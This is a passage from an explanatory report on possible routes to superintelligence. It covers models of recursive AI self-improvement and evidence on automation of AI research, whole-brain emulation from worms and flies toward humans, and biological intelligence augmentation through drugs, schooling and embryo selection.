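Software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

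The 17 months begin when AI does all AI research, and the calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else gets in the way. The result is also sensitive to r. The table below keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| r | Each doubling takes | Progress is ten times as fast after | The formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 21% longer than the last | Never | Never |
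| 1 | As long as the last | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | 13% less time than the last | 31 months | 34 months |
| 1.39 | 24% less time than the last | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.9 | 47% less time than the last | 9 months | 10 months |

The table includes 0.73 because the data don't rule it out. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies entirely above 1.

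The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because in the theory behind the equation λ is at most 1, since researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. A value above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. One possible explanation is that gains from the researchers' chips were attributed to the researchers themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly during the period the data cover, and that some inventions only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing but fairly small ones with little. This would make the estimates of r too high for a period when the supply of chips grows slowly. Even if r is 1.39, capping λ at 1 would lengthen the wait for a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23.

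Other errors could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, which leaves out anyone who contributed from a neighbouring one. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. The equation has been tested only at growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion. Acceleration is therefore a serious possibility, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that it is likely.

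### Chips, data and tasks that resist automation

Diminishing returns, which r measures, are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. Another is the supply of computing power and data, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they would reduce the computing power needed for training runs and experiments by the same factor. But experiments may not need to grow that much, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models.

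Data is a bigger problem in some fields than in others. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts. Much AI research is similar because an agent can change a program and measure the result. In biology, finding the answer often requires a slow and expensive experiment.

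Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Davidson's team disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about this weak-link problem. Chan and colleagues can address it only with theory, because nobody has good data on which tasks will stay with humans or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

The remaining source of delay is the wait for training runs, the largest of which can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but there is no direct evidence of how much improvement this allows.

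### Generation time

The equation understates the importance of waiting time because it treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain speeding up research immediately. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, and A grows without limit over those rounds.

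It makes surprisingly little difference how much each round achieves. Suppose two systems both start at A = 2. One squares its A in every round, and every round takes three months. The other only adds 1 per round, but each round takes half as long as the one before:

| Rounds completed | Squaring, three months per round | Adding 1, rounds that halve in length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, after 3 months | 3, after 3 months |
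| 2 | 16, after 6 months | 4, after 4.5 months |
| 5 | 4.3 billion, after 15 months | 7, after 5.8 months |
| 10 | A number with 309 digits, after 30 months | 12, about 4 hours short of 6 months |

The first system is always finite, while the second exceeds every finite number before the end of the sixth month, although it has barely started after ten rounds.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An agent can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

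Growth can still be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity, like the double exponential in the first section. Ord gets such a curve when A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. In continuous equations, this kind of growth needs a rather special formula, but with rounds of a fixed length, it occurs whenever doubling A more than doubles the gain per round.

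He considers the following sequence plausible. AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As machines take over the research, each generation takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until AI approaches some ceiling and levels off. The acceleration is temporary in this scenario, but it could still be dangerous, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

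### A worked example with a delay

Li and colleagues put the average values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 into the continuous equation and find that A reaches infinity after 16.65 months. The table of r values above gives 19 months because it fixes the first doubling at 4.5 months. Li and colleagues instead set the initial growth rate so that A would double in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. Because the rate rises from the start, the first doubling takes just under four months.

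They then add a delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. If the delay is three months, the AI systems doing research today are only as good as the best software of three months ago. With any fixed delay, even one day, the equation never reaches infinity, whatever the value of r.

With the three-month delay, A grows double exponentially, and its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If the software is 1,000 times better than at the start, it is a million times better about 6.4 months later and a trillion times better after another 6.4 months. This is technically not a singularity, but that is little reassurance. A physical limit would have to stop the growth before long, as Ord expects.

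Li and colleagues also find that a company could remove the infinity without any delay, by moving a growing share of its AI researchers to other work such as safety. At the average values, the share would have to reach 47% by the time A had grown tenfold and 85% by the time it had grown a thousandfold. Moving a constant share would only postpone the infinity.

Uncertainty about r matters more than any of these refinements. For illustration, Li and colleagues assume a probability distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Under this distribution, there is a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to infinity without a delay is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

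### How much of the research AI already does

AI companies report rapid automation. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says, based on ratings by its own models, that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

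In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration*, an update to its September report. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

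OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output depended only on its headcount, the first answer would mean that agents raise output by about two thirds. But these answers are the opinions of people who like the tools, and nobody tested them by taking the agents away.

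None of these figures is an estimate of r. Writing most of the code is also different from doing most of the research, because the remaining tasks can still delay the whole project.

Agents did less well in a test of a complete research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. The researchers' technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the researchers' technique produced.

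Owen and Bye say that AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and improve a system's score on a defined measure. It is clearly weaker at carrying out a whole project from start to finish. One training technique is a very small sample, but the result fits the distinction many of Field's interviewees drew between carrying out research and having good ideas.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, finds that AI systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But the studies it reviews don't yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

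### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is already speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster. The answer depends on how you measure it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. This horizon used to double roughly every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Chan and colleagues note that if the faster trend continues, AI will handle research projects of several months by mid-2028.

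That is a long extrapolation, because METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours. Ord's deeper objection is that the time horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails. A machine that never fails has an infinite score on that measure, but this only means that it is 100% reliable. Similarly, a model could reach an infinite time horizon on routine computer tasks and still be unable to learn on the job or come up with an original idea.

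Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows no recent acceleration. The best score has risen faster since early 2024 than it did before, but at a steady rate. This doesn't prove that the underlying progress is steady, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale used, as it does with chess ratings.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from a study that METR published in November 2026 after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR had access to interviews and internal test scores, including those of three unreleased models. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR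 ruled out greater computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If these figures are right, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence for the 80% figure from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the study, which appeared about two weeks before the company's planned stock-market listing at a value of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to want an independent replication, but they aren't evidence that the estimate is wrong. METR also reported less flattering findings, including that Anthropic's AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the main stages of training on its own.

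The study doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch's steady index, because it covers one company and includes models the public has never seen. Even if METR is right, it has not shown that r is above 1. Rodriguez describes a line that suddenly became about twice as steep in October 2025. A line that bends once and then stays straight shows a single speed-up, whereas feedback strong enough for an explosion would keep making the line steeper.

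Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. They rely on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which sets that level at the point where AI can keep accelerating progress even if companies add no more people or chips.

### What data would settle r

The companies hold most of the information that researchers still need to estimate r properly. Researchers need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. They also need a measure of software quality that covers the cost of both training and running a model. Current estimates use only training costs, although running costs determine how many of these AI systems a company can afford to run.

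Historical data can't easily separate the effects of researchers from those of chips, because both grew together, but a company could test them separately. It could give several teams the same research problem and vary the number of AI researchers while keeping the computing power for experiments fixed, then do the reverse. If progress stalled whenever the experiments ran short of chips, software alone would be unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion. Ord also wants companies to report their generation times, since these determine what kind of acceleration is possible.

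Even a good estimate of r would apply only to the measured range of A. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out a true singularity, because returns could rise or fall later. Chan and colleagues expect r to drop below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits, but they don't know how far off those limits are.

There might not be much time to collect the data either. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and has to distinguish steady from accelerating progress with a 5% chance of error. If each improvement makes the software 1% better, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months before the formula reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months.

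## Whole-brain emulation as the route

Whole-brain emulation would copy a design for a mind that already works, whereas AI developers have to invent one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, describes the plan, which is to take a particular brain, scan it in detail, and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original.

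A simulation only has to produce the right outward behaviour, while an emulation has to produce it through the same internal processes as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there isn't one.

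### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image them with electron microscopes. This destroys the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are at most about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop's participants generally agreed that scans need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

Software then has to trace each neuron through the images from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. It also has to estimate each synapse's strength and identify each neuron's probable cell type. The result is a database of the brain's parts.

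In the last step, a computer uses the database to calculate how every part changes from one moment to the next. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but these take only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that whole-brain emulation requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. You can run an old video game on an emulated console without knowing how the game works, as long as the emulator handles each instruction correctly. But researchers would still have to know which details of the brain to copy.

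### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail and estimates what most of them would require for a human brain running at normal speed:

| Level | What the model represents | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | No estimate | 0.00003 |
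| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^9 |
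| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate |

At level 5, for example, the roadmap divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments. Each compartment needs 1,000 calculations per time step, and there are 10,000 steps per second, which gives a total of 10^22 calculations per second.

The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop mattering. Computers have this property, since you can predict the result of a calculation without following every electron in the chip. Turbulent water lacks it because tiny eddies affect the large ones, and if the brain lacks it too, emulation would be infeasible. Most workshop participants thought that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough, but level 6 takes ten million times as much computing as level 4.

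The roadmap projected that $1 million would buy enough computing for level 4 between 2019 and 2042, and for level 5 between 2033 and 2068. At the 2025 price of Nvidia's RTX 5090, $1 million buys graphics cards rated at 5 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 calculations per second, depending on precision. That is enough for level 4 only at very low precision, and level 5 would take at least 6,000 times as much computing.

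These ratings also leave out the difficulty of storing the model and moving data between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider a more serious problem when emulating mammal brains. They estimate that one modern chip can do the calculations for a simple model of a mouse brain, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has less than a third of a terabyte.

### How a copied mind could become superhuman

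A perfect emulation of an ordinary person's brain would be no smarter than that person. But unlike a brain, an emulation is software, so you can run it on faster hardware, copy it, and edit it.

If a company scanned a good chip engineer's brain and ran 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed, each copy would get 100 years of thinking time per calendar year, and together they would do 100,000 years of work. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI has to match at least that much work in a year.

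The copies would not necessarily do as well as the experts in that definition, because they all start with the same knowledge and blind spots. But they could spend their first ten subjective years studying a thousand different subjects, which would take about five weeks of calendar time. Each copy would then be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and the group could be a collective superintelligence if it divided the work well.

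At level 4, the copies would need 10^23 calculations per second, or $60 billion to $2 trillion worth of graphics cards at 2025 prices. At level 5, they would need 10,000 times as many.

Editing might eventually produce minds that are better as well as faster. The company could add simulated neurons or change how strongly certain synapses respond, and restore a saved copy if the change did harm. But if it built the emulation without understanding how the brain works, it wouldn't know what to change. It could use trial and error, altering 1,000 copies in different ways and keeping the one that scores best on a test. Most random changes to a working brain would probably damage it, and the damaged copies might suffer. Speed and copying don't require editing the brain, so they are stronger reasons to expect emulations to become superhuman.

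### Hanson's forecast of an emulated society

Robin Hanson, who took part in the Oxford workshop, wrote the fullest forecast based on this route, *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulated person. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, that nobody can edit them much, and that they compete in a fairly free market. He then applies ordinary economics and social science to this scenario.

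Copying has the largest economic effect. When skilled human workers are scarce, their wages rise, and training more takes decades. An employer can copy an em engineer immediately. If an em costs $5 an hour to run, competition pushes the wage of every equally good engineer, human or em, down towards $5. Hanson therefore expects most ems to earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. Employers would repeatedly copy the most productive people, until most ems descended from fewer than a thousand humans.

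Hanson expects a typical brain emulation, or "em", to run about 1,000 times faster than a human. Many would be short-lived copies that split off to do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a slower speed. The economy might double every month or so, which is why Hanson considers ems a possible cause of the next, faster era of economic growth he anticipates. The em era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

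Humans could no longer earn a living by working, but people who owned shares or land might become very rich. An economy that doubles every month grows about 17-million-fold in two years, so even a small investment that kept pace would fund a retirement. People without savings would depend on charity or governments. Owners would also have to trust ems to respect their property for what would feel to the ems like centuries.

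*The Age of Em* is a counterexample to the strong version of Vinge's claim about prediction, since it makes detailed forecasts about a world run by superhuman minds. Hanson can make these forecasts only because he assumes that those minds stay psychologically human. Much of the forecast would no longer apply if developers learned to edit ems thoroughly, and it would also fail if another kind of AI did the same work more cheaply.

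### The worm that nobody has fully emulated

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons, is the obvious first animal to emulate. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Any modern computer can handle a model of that size, yet nobody has produced a convincing emulation.

Volunteers and scientists launched the OpenWorm project in 2011. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its virtual worm can crawl but can't yet match the rest of the animal's behaviour, such as following temperature gradients or learning. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and connects them to a virtual body. It reproduces only one behaviour, moving towards attractive chemicals in the same zigzag pattern as a real worm.

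One reason for the slow progress is that a wiring diagram contains little information about how each neuron responds to a signal. BAAIWorm's developers had suitable electrical measurements for only five representative neurons and had to infer the rest. In a separate experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

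Worms are an awkward test case, though. Few of their neurons are thought to fire the sharp electrical pulses that most neurons in larger animals use, and worms rely unusually heavily on signals outside the synapses. Failure to emulate the worm therefore doesn't prove that emulation would fail in other animals.

### A complete map of the fly brain

In 2024, a consortium called FlyWire published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain. It contains about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years.

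Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The map gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, and the team used separate predictions of the neurons' chemical messengers to infer whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. They adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which is the same throughout the model. They chose it so that stimulating sugar-sensing neurons had roughly the right effect on a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

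The model's output matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. In a separate study, a model of about 45,000 neurons in the visual system reproduced known responses to motion after its developers trained it on film clips.

These results show that wiring contains a lot of information about behaviour, at least in well-studied circuits. But the neurons in Shiu's model stay silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, say nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its normal resting level. The model therefore falls short of the roadmap's "functional brain emulation", which must produce a substantial range of normal activity, such as sleep or wakefulness.

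### The flies of 2026

In early 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had put a complete emulation of a fly's brain into a virtual body. Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026) described the virtual fly as walking, flying, cleaning its legs and finding food. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross expects people will eventually be able to copy their own consciousness.

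The demonstration used an existing brain model. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon's published code is based on Shiu's 2024 model, and that the company had not released the new part, the connection between brain and body. The virtual body also came from an earlier project, NeuroMechFly, according to Habertürk's *Meyve sineğinin beyni sanal ortamda canlandı! Dünyanın ilk tam beyin emülasyonu*. NeuroMechFly's developers had already made the body walk and groom with much simpler controllers. Habertürk and Holod both give the brain model's accuracy as 95%, but Zanichelli and colleagues report 91%.

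Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi* repeats a stronger claim, that no pre-written code or AI algorithm controls the fly's movements. This is doubtful because Shiu's model covers only the brain. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, roughly equivalent to our spinal cord, turns the brain's commands into leg movements. Other software must have done that job in the demonstration, and without the code outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour that software produced. The same article reports neuroscientists' objection that Eon had run a static map in a physics engine and had not uploaded a fly's personality or thoughts.

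A newer map covers a male fly's complete central nervous system, including the nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the map's open release and how programmers soon connected it to the games Doom and Minecraft and to Bitcoin trading. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most of them don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. One used Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music, and its creator said that it had overlearned one track and couldn't play others. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

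### From fly to mouse to human

Eon's next goal is a mouse brain, which it plans to emulate within two years. The gap is large, and the one from mouse to human is larger still:

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | About 140,000 | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | About 450 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ |
| Image data at 10-nanometre resolution | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
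| Largest volume imaged in enough detail to see synapses | Whole brain | 1 mm³ (0.2%) | 1 mm³ (0.00007%) |
| Mapping cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project, which published its results in 2025. The team first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of an awake mouse, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others. In the human sample, they had fully corrected 104 neurons.

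The costs in the table are only a rough guide. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the price of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, but prices are still falling. They expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1.40 to $14 per neuron. At those prices, mapping a human brain would cost between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. If the price per neuron instead fell from $100 by the same factor as it has since the worm, mapping a human brain would cost about $52 billion.

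### What a wiring diagram leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but reveals little about the molecules in it, which help determine how strongly it acts. Wiring diagrams also omit most of the brain's slower chemical signals. They show a single moment, while a living brain changes its connections as it learns. Two brains with the same wiring diagram could therefore behave differently.

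One reply is that researchers can measure the missing properties too. Expansion microscopy makes brain tissue swell so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. Researchers can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins. In one recent project, neurons produced different combinations of 18 added proteins, a kind of barcode that made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But current methods can label only about 20 proteins in the same tissue, and nobody has done this for a whole mammalian brain.

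Researchers might also learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. They would record the activity of a small animal's brain, map the same brain, and look for rules that connect the map to the activity. They could then apply those rules to a brain they had only mapped. This matters most for large animals, because light scatters in brain tissue and current methods can record only about 1% of a mouse's neurons at once. Mapping doesn't have this problem, because researchers can store a preserved brain for years.

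Nobody knows whether rules learned from flies or fish would work for humans. Even a model that matches the recordings may have the wrong neuron and synapse properties, because different combinations of them can produce the same activity. Experimenters can expose some of these errors by switching real neurons on or off and checking whether the same change in the model has the same effect.

An emulation doesn't have to be perfect. Sandberg and Bostrom note that real brains are noisy and still produce meaningful thoughts. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, its behaviour should be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

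### Whether AI will arrive first

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because its goal was well defined, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. They also listed AI as a technology that might overtake emulation, which now looks likely. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

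AI could help emulation catch up. Better tracing software has already cut key errors by a factor of ten or more, and AI systems capable of research might solve some of the remaining problems. But if emulation needs human-level AI to succeed, it can't be the first route to smarter-than-human intelligence. Partial success in emulation could also speed up AI development, because developers could use what they learned about the brain to design better AI without copying a person's brain.

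Some people would still prefer emulation to arrive before smarter-than-human AI, because they hope a mind modeled on the human brain would be easier to align with human values. That is a reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make emulation more likely to arrive first. Emulation would matter most to the Singularity if AI progress stalled for decades.

### What would show that the route works

By the roadmap's standard, an "individual brain emulation" must resemble the brain it came from more closely than any other brain. Researchers could test this in flies. Even among genetically identical flies, some consistently prefer to turn left and others right. Suppose one team records the preferences of ten flies, and another team scans the brains and builds the emulations without seeing those records. If preferences are evenly split, the chance of matching all ten by guessing is 1 in 1,024.

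A simple difference between the two halves of the brain might explain a turning habit, so memory would be a better test. Researchers could train each fly to avoid one of two smells, then see which smell its emulation avoids without further training. The builders wouldn't know which smell each fly had learned to avoid, so they couldn't tune the emulation to match. Success would show that the scan had captured something the animal learned during its life.

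Zebrafish larvae may allow an even more detailed test. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and are mapping the same animal's brain. They could build a model from the map and check its predictions for each neuron against recordings they hadn't used to build it.

Zanichelli and colleagues think a successful mouse emulation would probably trigger massive investment in emulating human brains. For this route to lead to superhuman intelligence, the emulations would also have to stay sane and keep learning for a long time. An emulated engineer running at 100 times human speed would live through a year about every three and a half days. The models of fly and worm brains described here don't yet learn from experience.

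## Biological augmentation as the route

Biological augmentation tries to improve a brain that already works, so nobody has to design a mind or copy one. The proposed methods range from taking pills to having babies with edited genes. Producing even one person significantly smarter than anyone alive would meet the Singularity Institute's definition of the Singularity.

That person would have to be extremely unusual. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest among eight billion people should be a little over six standard deviations above average, or around 195. No test can measure scores that high, so the number only indicates rarity. A treatment that raised an average child's IQ to 150 would be a major achievement, but more than three million people are already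 at that level.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) compares most of the known options for raising human intelligence, though he says the numbers in his summary table are made up. He aims for intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in a trillion would reach. He wants many people at that level because he thinks nobody alive can solve the philosophical problems that AGI raises.

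### Drugs, training and school

Benson-Tilsen dismisses smart drugs and brain training as "weaksauce". Drug trials support him. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled studies of healthy adults and found that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved mental performance by about 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. Those gains would equal about two and three IQ points, respectively, but many of the tests measured narrow skills such as memory and attention. Brain-training games mostly make people better at the games.

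School works better, with each extra year of education raising IQ by one to five points, according to a 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. But most people in rich countries already spend more than ten years in school, and few would expect even decades more to produce superhuman intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen explains the lack of easy gains with "Algernon's law", named after a laboratory mouse in a science-fiction story. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already. So a change that raises intelligence should either have a drawback or be one that evolution couldn't produce.

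The law has exceptions. A brain that burned more energy would have been a serious disadvantage during a famine, but it would hardly matter to someone with plenty of food. People can also select for intelligence much more strongly than nature did, and they may accept having fewer descendants in exchange for it.

### Choosing one embryo in ten

Fertility clinics already test embryos for serious inherited diseases. To select for intelligence, a clinic would instead calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants, and implant the embryo with the highest score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. Their estimate comes down to a multiplication:

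average gain = selection intensity × spread among siblings × accuracy of the predictor

Selection intensity is how far the best of a group stands above the group's average, in standard deviations. For the best of ten, it is 1.54. The spread is 7.5 IQ points, because it counts only genetic differences between siblings. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, and siblings differ by half of that, the variance among them is 15² × ½ × ½ = 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. A perfect predictor has an accuracy of 1:

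1.54 × 7.5 × 1 = 11.5 IQ points

Even the best real scores explain only up to 11% of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people, a correlation of 0.33. A couple choosing among their own embryos needs to predict differences between siblings, which is harder. Children with high scores tend to have richer and better-educated parents, which helps a score predict differences between families but not within one.

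*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) compared how well polygenic scores predicted traits in 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins and in 6,972 unrelated people in Britain. Within families, the scores kept only about half of their predictive power for cognitive traits but most of it for height. Socioeconomic status accounted for much of the loss.

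Halving the correlation leaves about 0.166. This is a correlation with test scores, which also differ for reasons other than genes, so the calculation needs the wider spread of siblings' actual IQs. That spread is about 10.6 points if siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5:

1.54 × 10.6 × 0.166 = 2.7 IQ points

So the gain shrinks by more than three quarters. Testing more embryos helps less than you might expect:

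| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with a correlation of 0.166 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 5.7 points |

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, simulated the children of many different couples and reached a similar figure, an average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. With ten embryos, the gain would be about three points, according to a press report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Karavani and colleagues also looked at real families with many children and found that the child with the highest score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

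Even these estimates assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but some embryos don't survive freezing, others fail to implant, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis on gwern.net, modelled these losses for two groups of fertility patients. With the best score available in 2016, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

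One commercial developer claims a much better predictor. It reports a correlation with general ability of about 0.45 within families, after correcting for the unreliability of short IQ tests. That would mean a gain of about seven IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The correction is reasonable and explains part of the gap with Lin and colleagues, who didn't use it. But the developer keeps its scoring method secret, so outsiders can't check the result. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the industry, puts the upper bound for this type of predictor at six points and notes that the same person's results can differ by eight points between two tests.

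None of this would produce a superhuman, but small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 2.7 points, it would be one in 420, and with 11.5 points it would be one in 80. A society with nine times as many such people might do much better science, but it would be closer to a collective superintelligence than to a single superhuman mind. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, depending on how many parents take part. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, probably no more than about a tenth of Americans would ever go through fertility treatment for embryo selection.

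### What parents can buy

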